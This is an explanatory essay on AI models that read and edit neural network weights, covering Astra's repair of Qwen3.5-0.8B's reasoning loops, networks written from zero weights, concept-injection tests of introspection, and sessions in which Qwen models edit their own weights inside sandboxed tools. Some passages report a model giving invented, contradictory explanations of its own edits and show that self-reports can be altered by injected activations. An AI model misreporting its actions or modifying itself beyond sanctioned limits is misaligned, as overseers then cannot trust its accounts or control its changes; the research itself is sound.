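Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It tends to get stuck, writing versions of "Wait, let me reconsider" over and over until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, 93.0% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit, and it scored 7.9%.

Astra could read and change Qwen's weights in a Python session. It could also run Qwen on a batch of practice problems up to 50 times, but it never saw the test problems. Astra noticed the loops and traced them to a direction that the feed-forward steps of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. *Self-WSP* (2026), a study of a small model that edits itself, reports that Astra computed this direction from Qwen's activations.

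Astra then picked 64 neurons in each of the two layers and subtracted the direction from their output weights. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. Inc. Russia reported that the session took about 20.3 hours.

The table gives results for this session and two with smaller budgets. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

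| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited, 10 passes | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited, 25 passes | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited, 50 passes | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

### Subtracting a direction from a matrix

The neurons' outputs are the columns of the second feed-forward matrix, $W$. Each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active at strength 1. If $u$ is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, the edit to the chosen columns is

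$$W' = W - c\,u u^{\top} W$$

Here $u^{\top}W$ gives the component of each column along $u$, and multiplying by $u$ turns those components back into vectors. With $c = 1$, the edit removes exactly that component from each column. Concept ablation does the same to activations instead of weights.

Suppose there are two neurons and two dimensions, with $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron writes (2, 1), which has a reading of 2 along $u$. The other writes (4, −3), which is at right angles to $u$ and has a reading of zero. With $c = 1$,

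$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&-3\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&4\\-0.6&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron no longer writes anything along $u$, and the other neuron is unchanged.

Astra's edit went further. Syed (2026) compared the released weights with the originals in *A Bias in Disguise* and found that $c$ was 6. In the example, the first column becomes (−5.2, −8.6), and its component along $u$ goes from 2 to −10. The edited neurons write five times as much along $u$ as before, in the opposite direction.

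This makes sense if other parts of the network also write along $u$. Suppose they contribute 12 and the first neuron contributes 2. Removing the neuron's contribution leaves a total of 12, but reversing and enlarging it to −10 leaves 2. Syed's measurements are consistent with this explanation. When Qwen was looping, the cosine between its activations and $u$ was 0.214 at layer 15 and 0.244 at layer 19, and the edit lowered these to 0.065 and 0.099. The 64 neurons also write about 40–55% more along $u$ in looping text than in text that finishes, so the edit subtracts more along $u$ when the model is looping.

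### What Qwen could already do

Takehi and colleagues wrote that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out", and did not claim that it made Qwen better at mathematics. The best evidence for their explanation is the unedited model's score with thinking mode switched off, when it rarely loops. Syed found that it scored 41.0% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on GSM8K in that mode. Switching off thinking mode therefore gives most of the improvement without editing the weights.

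Syed's tests with a limit of 4,096 tokens support the same conclusion. The unedited model scored 15.4% in thinking mode but finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 problems, so nearly all of its correct answers must have come from unfinished reasoning. It could identify the end of a solution, even though it seldom reached one. When Syed gave it finished texts from a model repaired by a different method, it assigned a probability above one half to stopping at the same place in 94% of them.

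As a control, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to between 7.0% and 7.7% after editing, however many passes Astra had. A Russian news report on the study, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) ("Like gene editing for neural networks"), explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that an edit could remove.

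*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 16 more editing runs with Astra. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the best edit for mathematics added 29.45 percentage points, and the best edit for following instructions added 36.72. On the much stronger Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 97.7% of MATH-500, the largest gain on any of seven benchmarks was about 3 points. In six of the 16 runs, Astra kept the original weights because the gains from its edits had not carried over to further practice problems.

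The edit for mathematics also raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points. An edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench raised it by only 17.11 points. These results are consistent with both edits removing the same obstacle. On SciCode, which requires complete working programs for scientific problems, the small model scored zero before and after editing.

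Other uses of the method also connect existing skills to new inputs. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which Astra edited 65 word embeddings in a robot's control network. In simulation, the robot's success rate on reworded instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The robot could presumably already do the tasks, since only the wording was unfamiliar.

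### A cheaper repair by gradient descent

Syed spent about $49 on rented computing to compare Astra's edit with ordinary training of an equally small set of weights, which the MIT study had not done. He collected correct answers that Qwen had written with thinking off and rewrote them so that the same reasoning appeared in thinking mode and then ended. He used these examples to find the weights with the largest gradients and trained only those.

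Training 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0% with a 4,096-token limit, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough for most of the gain. Under the same settings, Astra's edit scored about 19%.

Astra's edit does better when Qwen can use more tokens. Syed repeated the comparison with the MIT study's limit of 32,768 tokens and its penalty on repeating words, and counted only finished answers. Astra's edit scored 52.1%, while the gradient edits scored just under 46%. Halving every weight change in the larger gradient edit raised its score to 46.7%. But the typical answer with Astra's edit used 23,000 tokens, and the full-strength gradient edits led at every limit up to 16,000 tokens.

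Combining Astra's edit with the larger gradient edit at half strength gave 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Syed chose that strength from three options using the test results, so the figure is slightly inflated, although quarter strength still gave 59.8%.

Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves Qwen's reasoning and that the gradient edit then makes it stop in time. When the model with Astra's edit finished an answer, it was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a model with a gradient edit. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first model finished only about two thirds of its answers, probably on the easier problems. The higher total score is better evidence that long reasoning helps, but it doesn't show that the reasoning came from the edit, because the unedited model almost never got far enough to be judged.

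The small size of Astra's edit is also less impressive than it looks. Syed found that training 1,398 random weights achieved almost nothing, but training 139,750 random weights raised the score to 43.4%. When gradient descent trained roughly as many weights as Astra edited, it hardly mattered which ones they were.

The paper's title refers to how the gradient edits work. Qwen's layers have no biases to store a steering vector in, so training used a few nearly constant neurons in the first three layers instead. One of them has an average activation of −2.69 and usually stays within a few hundredths of that. Adding a vector $\Delta$ to that neuron's column therefore changes the layer's output by about $-2.69\,\Delta$ at every token, as a bias would. On 96 problems, adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave 45.8%, slightly more than the edit they were derived from, so at least this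 part of the repair is ordinary steering stored in the weights.

### Many places to fix one fault

In Kundu's replication, Claude made a different repair, which raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 passes and to 58.1% with 50. Kundu's practice tool also gave Claude average activations for looping and finished answers, so the task may have been easier than Astra's.

All of Claude's edits acted on the model's output. They changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and shrank all token scores by a constant factor. Shrinking the scores makes the model's choices more random. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the lower-scoring one 12% of the time, or 27% if the scores are halved. Users can get the same effect by raising the sampling temperature, a standard setting. Kundu found that this alone accounted for about a third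 of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions.

Astra itself found other repairs when Hu and colleagues ran it three more times on the same task. All three edits were in layer 23, the last one, but they had little else in common:

| Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

Edits to the first three layers, two middle layers, the last layer and the output all stopped many of the loops. As with edited facts, a successful repair is weak evidence of where the original fault lies. The direction that Astra found varies with looping, so it is connected with the fault, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the source.

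### Networks written from nothing

In other experiments, Astra received a network whose weights were all zero and had to fill them in. For three simple video games, it had the rules and the source code but no data, no tools and no chance to test its work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. The table compares the networks' game scores with those of networks that the MIT group trained by reinforcement learning.

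| Game | Written by Astra (MIT) | Written by Astra (Turing Institute) | Trained for 100 million steps | Trained for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 514, 550 and 307 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 26 on average | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 66 on average | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The trained networks are probably a weak baseline, because Goworek and colleagues cite a well-tuned network that scored 679 on Breakout. Still, Astra's networks play well, and Astra didn't simply reproduce memorized networks. Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks that play Breakout with left and right swapped or with the board upside down. These new networks averaged 515, while the network Astra had written for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions.

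The written networks look very different from trained ones. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four others compute the column where the ball will come down, and the next layer sends the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, separately, to turn the network back into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

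The networks are therefore programs that Astra designed and then translated into weights. The translation is the recent advance. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31.

Claude's networks for the board game Go show how a rule becomes weights. A stone in Go is close to capture when only one of the points next to it is still empty. Imagine a unit that detects this for a single enemy stone away from the edge. Let $e$ be 1 if the enemy stone is there and 0 if it isn't, and let $n$ be the number of neighbouring points that the player's own stones occupy. The unit computes

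$$\text{ReLU}(n + 2e - 4)$$

With an enemy stone and three occupied neighbours, this gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. It gives 0 for an enemy stone with two occupied neighbours, and also for an empty point surrounded by four of the player's stones. Six numbers are enough to make the network distinguish two positions that it previously treated alike. Claude's real networks use many such units, and the more elaborate ones follow whole chains of connected stones.

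Claude wrote a network without being able to watch it play, and the network won between 85% and 94% of its games against three trained networks. Kundu points out that these opponents were weak. Claude noted that its networks can't predict whether a group of stones will survive in the long run, which is hard to reduce to a rule.

### When there is no program to translate

Recognising handwritten digits is a task that people do easily but can't fully describe. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for it under the same conditions, without seeing any of the images. On 10,000 test images, the results were:

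| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same size, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks checked for strokes, bars and loops, and compared them with several imagined versions of each digit. They recognised most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines. Guessing would have scored about 10%, so Astra turned a rough description of digits into working weights, but that description left out most of what a network learns from examples during training.

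Kundu found the same limit on Acrobot, a control task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip upwards. For tasks with a well-known solution, Claude wrote that solution into the network. It had no equally good solution for Acrobot, and its untested networks did much worse than one trained for 100,000 steps.

A little feedback on the results evidently lets an editor write more into a network than it knew at the start. When Claude could watch its Acrobot network in five batches of trial runs, the network beat the one trained for 100,000 steps. In a version of Breakout where the input was an unlabelled list of 128 numbers, Claude used 25 batches to work out what some of the numbers meant. Its two networks scored 184.7 and 92.1, compared with 51.2 for its best untested one.

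### Reading the network that is already there

To add something to a trained network, an editor has to know what the network already represents. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra, given only a network's weights, could name the game the network played for all four of their games. Goworek and colleagues found that both Astra and Claude named the game correctly every time for the same networks.

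Most of this information is in the input layer. The networks receive the board as a grid, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If nothing ever appears in a square of a channel, training never changes the weights leading from it. The input layer therefore holds a rough map of where things appear in the game. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, showed that a few lines of code can turn these weights into a picture where people can see the Breakout paddle or the Pac-Man maze.

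Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. Astra recovered the layouts well. In an early network for Whac-A-Mole, which used only six of the nine holes, it identified exactly those six. But it mostly failed to recover how the games worked. For example, it inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand there and use the "do nothing" action to hit them.

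Claude often guessed when the weights didn't make the answer obvious. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three language models, trained on English, Python code and romanised Japanese, and Claude identified the training text as English all 15 times. In the same runs, it always found the part of the network that copies repeated text, using a matrix multiplication method that interpretability researchers had worked out years before. Neel Nanda similarly described Astra's work as surprisingly capable old-school interpretability research.

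### Are the written networks a counterexample?

The written networks are hard to explain if editing can only remove obstacles. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so it has no features. This is a rare case where we can be certain, without prompts or probes, that a feature was absent before the edit. After Astra's edit, the Breakout network distinguishes a ball that will land to the left of the paddle from one that will land to the right, even in positions that nobody listed in advance. Astra gave the network a distinction that it did not represent before, and by that standard the edit added something.

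Like any teacher, Astra already had the concept it taught. AlphaZero also had its chess concepts before the student network learned them, but that student needed examples and gradient descent, whereas Astra wrote the distinction directly into Qwen's weights.

It wrote a feature, though, which falls well short of a concept in the demanding sense. The Breakout network can use where the ball will land only to decide how to move the paddle, and it can't combine the idea with others. The network is closer to the thermostat than to a person who understands bouncing balls. An empty network also has no other abilities to damage and nothing the new feature has to fit in with.

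Repairing trained game networks is a harder test. In the MIT study, a simulated car kept driving into a ramp and stalling. Astra gave the network a strategy it had failed to learn by changing 3.5% of its 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. The path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the original network drives the rest of the way.

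Claude's repairs were mostly cruder. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, but the trained network only pushed it to the right. Claude added a unit that detects which way the car is moving and made the network push in that direction. The success rate went from 0% to at least 99.9% in all five attempts. But in four of them, Claude disconnected the units that training had produced, so these repairs replaced the old network more than they taught it.

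The failure with Gemma doesn't show that weight editing can never add an ability. Ordinary training also changes weights, and could presumably make Gemma somewhat better at algebra, but Astra didn't find such a change within 50 passes. In the games, Astra had a short rule that solved the problem, and the inputs the rule needed were labelled. It had no such rule for Gemma's algebra mistakes, which had many causes spread over unlabelled activations.

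A language model could be tested under conditions closer to those of the games. The cipher that Riché and colleagues invented would be a suitable task, because its rule fits in one sentence and no prompt could get their model to use it. If Astra could write the cipher into a language model's weights without damaging that model's other abilities, that would be much stronger evidence that it can add something new than the repair of Qwen. None of these studies tried anything similar.

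## A model inspecting and editing itself

GPT-6 Astra used tools to study Qwen from the outside. A model working on itself might have an advantage if it could tell something about its own activations without tools. Asking the model doesn't show whether it can, because its training text includes many descriptions people give of their own minds, and it can imitate these whatever its activations are. Self-verbalization, in which a model describes a word it has learned, has the same weakness.

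### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic used steering to make such reports checkable. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded Claude's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the vector to Claude's activations while it answered a prompt that explained that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

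The yes-or-no part of the question matters because, if Claude were asked only what it was thinking about, the vector could push the word "bread" into the reply, as ordinary steering does. To answer yes, Claude has to detect that something in its activations doesn't fit the conversation. A trial counted as a success only if Claude said yes before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have detected the concept by reading its own reply.

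Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the injection strength and layer that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. When nothing was injected, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

To test whether the vectors simply made Claude more likely to say yes, Lindsey added them during unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude didn't say yes more often. Another version of the prompt let Claude talk about any concept after saying no, so it didn't have to say yes to bring up an injected concept such as bread. It still detected 18% of the injections. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed only 9 out of 100.

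Claude's reports can match its activations only loosely. When the vector for "ocean" was injected, Claude once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Claude was given no explanation of the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Claude also added details the experiment can't confirm, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

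In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally called it an accident. When he also added the word's vector to the activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as its own. Its reports therefore depend on its earlier activations, so anyone who can change those activations can change the reports.

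### An ability that training brings out

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection experiment with 500 concepts on open models, including Gemma 3 27B. With the original prompt, Gemma gave no false alarms. Before its assistant training, the same model reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected.

The researchers used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published snapshots from each stage of training, to find when the change occurred. The ability appeared when training began to contrast preferred answers with rejected ones. Training the model to imitate good answers didn't produce it.

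In Gemma, detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate parts of the network. Features just after the layer where the concept is injected respond to disturbances along many different directions. They suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Other, later layers identify the concept, so a model can detect that something is unusual without being able to say what it is.

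Gemma can also detect many more injections than it does by default. At a moderate strength, it noticed 10.8% of injections, and it both noticed and correctly named 4.6%. Removing the refusal direction raised these figures to 63.8% and 24.1%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Training a single bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without extra false alarms. Because this change is so small, it probably elicited an ability the model already had.

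### What a model leaves out of its reports

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. The lens picks out concepts that the model is ready to mention, even if it doesn't.

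The researchers call these representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of intermediate layers. According to Goltsev (2026), in *The Model's Inner Stage*, removing it destroys flexible reasoning but leaves fluent writing intact. If so, a model can put into words only a privileged part of its computation, and the cause of a fault may lie outside that part.

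A model may also fail to report information that its activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied this with two networks that start as copies of Qwen3-8B. One, $V$, describes an activation vector $h$ in words, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training reduces the error

$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

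so a useful description has to carry information about the vector.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions contain many false claims, though a short final phase of training that rewarded accuracy reduced them. A trained translator produces the descriptions, so the model isn't introspecting unaided, and the descriptions still don't show which weights to change.

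### A 27B model's session on its own weights

A model therefore needs tools to edit itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave such tools to Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the model that Astra repaired. Their paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, takes up an idea that the MIT study had left for future work, which is to have a model edit its own weights.

Each session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model then takes one action per turn. It can run Python code that reads or changes its weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or collect its activations on texts it chooses. It can run the network on at most 20 batches and run code at most 200 times. The software blocks gradients and optimizers. It also blocks changes to the output layer and uniform rescaling of a whole matrix, which rules out repairs like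 Claude's that act on the final token scores.

The edits apply only to the copy that answers the problems, so the model that writes the code keeps its original weights. It gets its activations as numbers from a tool, as Astra did. The procedure doesn't rely on the introspection that Lindsey measured. Fan and colleagues also don't test whether the model edits itself better than it would edit another model of the same size.

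### The paired test

The model judges an edit by answering the same problems with and without it, using the same random seeds. For each problem $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. Over $m$ problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \hat{\delta})^2}$$

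Comparing the model before and after the edit on each problem keeps differences in difficulty between problems from obscuring the edit's effect. Suppose each version answers four problems twice, and the edited version gets one more answer right on two of them. The differences in the fraction of correct answers are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the average gain is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. With so few problems, even a gain this large could easily be luck.

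In an early version of the procedure, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. In one session, it withdrew its edit. In another, its edit raised accuracy on held-out problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely statistically significant difference.

In the main version, the software also tests the final edit on 256 reserved practice problems before the model submits or withdraws it. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions of this kind, which differ only in their random seeds. The last column gives accuracy on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem. Accuracy without an edit is 57.2%.

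| Session | Final edit | Gain on reserved problems | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster forgetting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction reversed in the last layer | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 3 | None | – | – |
| 4 | None | – | – |
| 5 | Changed forgetting rate in 1 layer | 0.2 points | withdrawn |
| 6 | Changed forgetting rate in 9 layers | 0.2 points | withdrawn |
| 7 | None | – | – |
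| 8 | Slightly faster forgetting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are well beyond chance. In session 8, 439 answers were right only with the edit and 182 only without it. But a typical session gained much less, and the average gain is about 1.4 points if the five withdrawals count as no change. The reserved problems were also a rough guide, since the best edit and the one that gained almost nothing scored the same on them.

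Fan and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't build on one another. If sessions 2 and 8 had been swapped, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. Three different results come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

### What the best edit changed

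Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size. In the standard design, each part of the layer multiplies its old memory at every token by

$$\gamma = \exp\big(-e^{A}\,\ln(1 + e^{a+b})\big)$$

Here $a$ depends on the token, while $A$ and $b$ are stored weights. If $A$ and $a + b$ are both zero, the layer keeps half of its old memory at each token. The edit from session 8 adds 0.5 to $b$ in every such layer, which lowers the share to 38% in this example. The model's own explanation was that faster forgetting would keep its long reasoning from getting stuck.

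Session 2 used the same kind of edit as Astra's repair of the smaller Qwen. The model found the direction between its activations on finished and unfinished answers, then subtracted five times the component along that direction from what the last layer writes.

### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit can fail to help because the editor is poor or because no suitable edit exists. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one feed-forward matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the originals. They then had the undamaged model attempt a repair, telling it only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

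The copy solved none of the 200 held-out problems. After several failed guesses, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 times the median in any other. The model then capped every weight at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 undamaged ones it had also flagged.

| Version of the copy | Accuracy on text problems |
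|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| Model's full repair | 33.0% |
| Its change to the damaged matrix alone | 55.0% |
| Its changes to the other 19 matrices alone | 0.5% |

The model had found the fault, but its unnecessary changes undid much of the repair. On six sets of image tasks that the model never saw during the session, the full repair raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

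The repair filled the damaged rows with values essentially unrelated to the original ones. Limiting the size of these values mainly kept them from overwhelming the rest of the network. The copy could solve mathematics problems and read images again because the weights needed for those tasks were elsewhere and intact.

This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault from its weights, though the fault was easy to spot. The copy worked about as well as before when the random numbers were 20 or 60 times as spread out as the originals, and it broke only when the damage was large enough to stand out in a simple check. A harder test would shuffle the rows of whole matrices until the copy failed, since shuffling leaves the largest and median weights unchanged.

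### Do only large models manage it?

Fan and colleagues conclude that this ability emerges with scale, because smaller models in the same family failed. The 2B model wrote code that mostly crashed, described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit. The 4B model kept adding edits although its tests showed that they destroyed its accuracy, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model submitted mostly random changes that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. All three also failed to repair damaged copies of themselves.

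But each smaller model had only one reported session on its own weights. The 27B model withdrew its edit in most of its sessions, including the one with the smaller models' token limit, so a single failure is weak evidence of what a model could do with more attempts. The smaller models also worked without the final check on reserved problems, which would probably have exposed the 9B model's edit. Their behaviour does support the narrower conclusion that they were worse than the 27B model at running experiments and acting on the results.

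### A much smaller model, with a search around it

*Self-WSP* shows how much self-editing depends on the procedure around the model. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra repaired, as both the editor and the network being edited. The model can only choose one or two tensors (blocks of weights such as a matrix) from a list of 318, read some statistics and sample values, and fill in a form that specifies an edit.

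A separate program tests each proposed edit by applying it to a copy of the model and having the copy answer two batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit if the score doesn't fall on either batch and the total number of correct answers rises by enough. The edited model then proposes the next edit, so the model doing the editing also changes, unlike in Fan and colleagues' sessions.

The highest scores come from selected runs. For each setting, the researchers ran the procedure 12 or 24 times and tested the three runs that gained most on separate validation questions. They also tested several runs they had chosen before starting, regardless of outcome. The table compares the two groups on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

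| Version of the 0.8B model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Average of six runs designated in advance | 36.5% | 14.7% |
| Best selected run from the original model | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| Best selected run after further rounds | 62.2% | 32.2% |

Ordinary runs therefore improved the model substantially, but by about half as much as the best run on GSM8K and less than half as much on MATH-500. On GSM8K validation questions, 11 of 24 runs gained more than 23 points, while the other 13 gained less than 10.

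Further rounds mostly helped the runs that the researchers later selected. Of the three designated MATH-500 runs that continued, one gained three points, one ended where it began, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. In another comparison, the program used the original model to propose every edit, even after the solver had changed. On average, this worked about as well as using the edited model, so there is no clear evidence that editing the model made it better at proposing edits.

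### Invented reasons and random edits

Most of the 61.0% score came from an edit that was a lucky mistake. The model retrieved the number −1.979, the average of the stored weights $A$ in its first layer. It added that number to every $A$ in the layer and multiplied part of another tensor by it. Its output described the edit as undoing an earlier, mistaken multiplication of the weights by this number. That explanation contradicts the edit, because undoing a multiplication would require dividing.

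By the formula above, lowering $A$ makes the first layer forget more slowly. In the earlier example, the layer would keep 91% of its memory at each token instead of 50%. The 27B model's best edit instead made its layers forget faster. The models and layers differ, but this difference in effect is consistent with the variety of successful repairs by Astra and Claude.

Other explanations had even less to do with the edits. One read in full, "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question. Which layer the model edited depended largely on the order in which the program listed the tensors. When the list began with the first layer, 62% of usable edits changed that layer, compared with 2.9% when the order was random.

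The researchers then replaced the model with a program that chose edits at random, and tested those edits by the same rules. With the tensors in random order, the best randomly edited model scored 32.8% on GSM8K, and the best self-edited model scored 31.9%. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%. Random search found no improvement there in the number of attempts the model was allowed, but reached 13.6% with about 70% more attempts.

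The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on MATH-500. The comparison doesn't cover the highest scores, because those came from the ordered list and the researchers haven't run random search with it. They also designed the ordered version after seeing the results of the random one.

A random edit can help because the original model loops on most questions, so anything that breaks the loops can raise its score. In a separate trial of 352 single random edits, 24 raised the model's GSM8K score by more than ordinary variation, and 78 lowered it by more than that. The best edit scored 22.3% on the full test, compared with 22.0% for a simpler repair by Astra that set 256 columns of one matrix to zero.

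### What the edits gained

Nearly all of the 0.8B model's newly correct answers were to questions that the original model had failed to finish answering. Across the edited versions, accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of unfinished answers rose.

The figures for the 27B model point the same way. An answer earns no credit if its reasoning is still going when the tokens run out, so dividing overall accuracy by the share of finished answers gives accuracy on the answers that finished:

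| Version of the 27B model | Ran out of tokens | Correct overall | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The edits made the model finish more often, but its finished answers were no more reliable. The problems it newly finished may have been harder than average, so its reasoning could have improved slightly even though its accuracy held steady. Giving the unedited model more tokens would be one way to check. If it then reached 63.8%, the edit would have saved computation without making the model able to solve anything new.

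The two studies mostly demonstrate ways to draw out existing abilities, and neither shows that a model gained a new distinction or skill. Fan and colleagues didn't probe the 27B model for features that appeared only after an edit, and the damaged copy regained abilities it had before the damage. Both studies measured success on mathematics the models could often already do, and both used reference answers to guide the editing.

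### A control for understanding

*Self-WSP* recommends comparing an editor with a random search that has the same interface and budget, and reporting runs designated in advance, to separate understanding from search. Fan and colleagues report no such comparison. Such a comparison is especially important for the edit from session 8, because it adds a single number to one kind of weight throughout the network. The model could also test up to four edits in one batch. A random search over the same simple changes, with the same final check and option to withdraw, might find an equally good edit. A fair comparison would include all sessions of both kinds, including those that ended without an edit.

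Even clearly beating random search wouldn't prove understanding. An editor that always starts at the top of a list could beat random choices if the most useful weights happened to come first. A stricter control would keep the editor, the tools and the tests but make the readings uninformative. For example, the software could randomly mix finished and unfinished answers before averaging their activations, or return weight statistics from the wrong layers.

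The tests of each edit would still be accurate, so an editor that relied on trial and error should succeed about as often as before. An editor that used the readings to work out its changes should do much worse. If the 27B model's gains disappeared with inaccurate readings but remained with accurate ones, that would be good evidence that it had understood something about the fault.

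## Whether a new concept can be more than a combination of old features

Astra's Breakout networks started with every weight at zero, so they had no features to combine. In most of the other cases, researchers started with a trained model and got it to use or combine concepts it already had. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can do more than this.

### Fodor's argument

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor held that people think in an inner language with a stock of basic terms. A concept is primitive if it isn't made up of other concepts. As Rule and Piantadosi (2025) explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, his argument about learning runs roughly as follows:

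1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. The learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts they already have.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the concept they are learning.
4. If that concept is a combination, such as "small or red", the learner could already express it, and testing only shows that it fits the examples.
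5. If the concept is primitive, no other concepts express it, so the learner can state the correct hypothesis only if they already have the concept.
6. Nobody can therefore learn a primitive concept, and learning can't increase the range of things a mind can express.

By 1981, Fodor had added that nearly all concepts with a one-word name are primitive, even "carburetor". In *LOT 2* (2008), he decided he didn't need this claim. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) quotes his example of someone learning a concept that covers whatever is green or triangular. To test the hypothesis that the concept covers those things, the learner has to think about the property of being green or triangular. Fodor held that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it, and concluded that nobody can learn a combination either.

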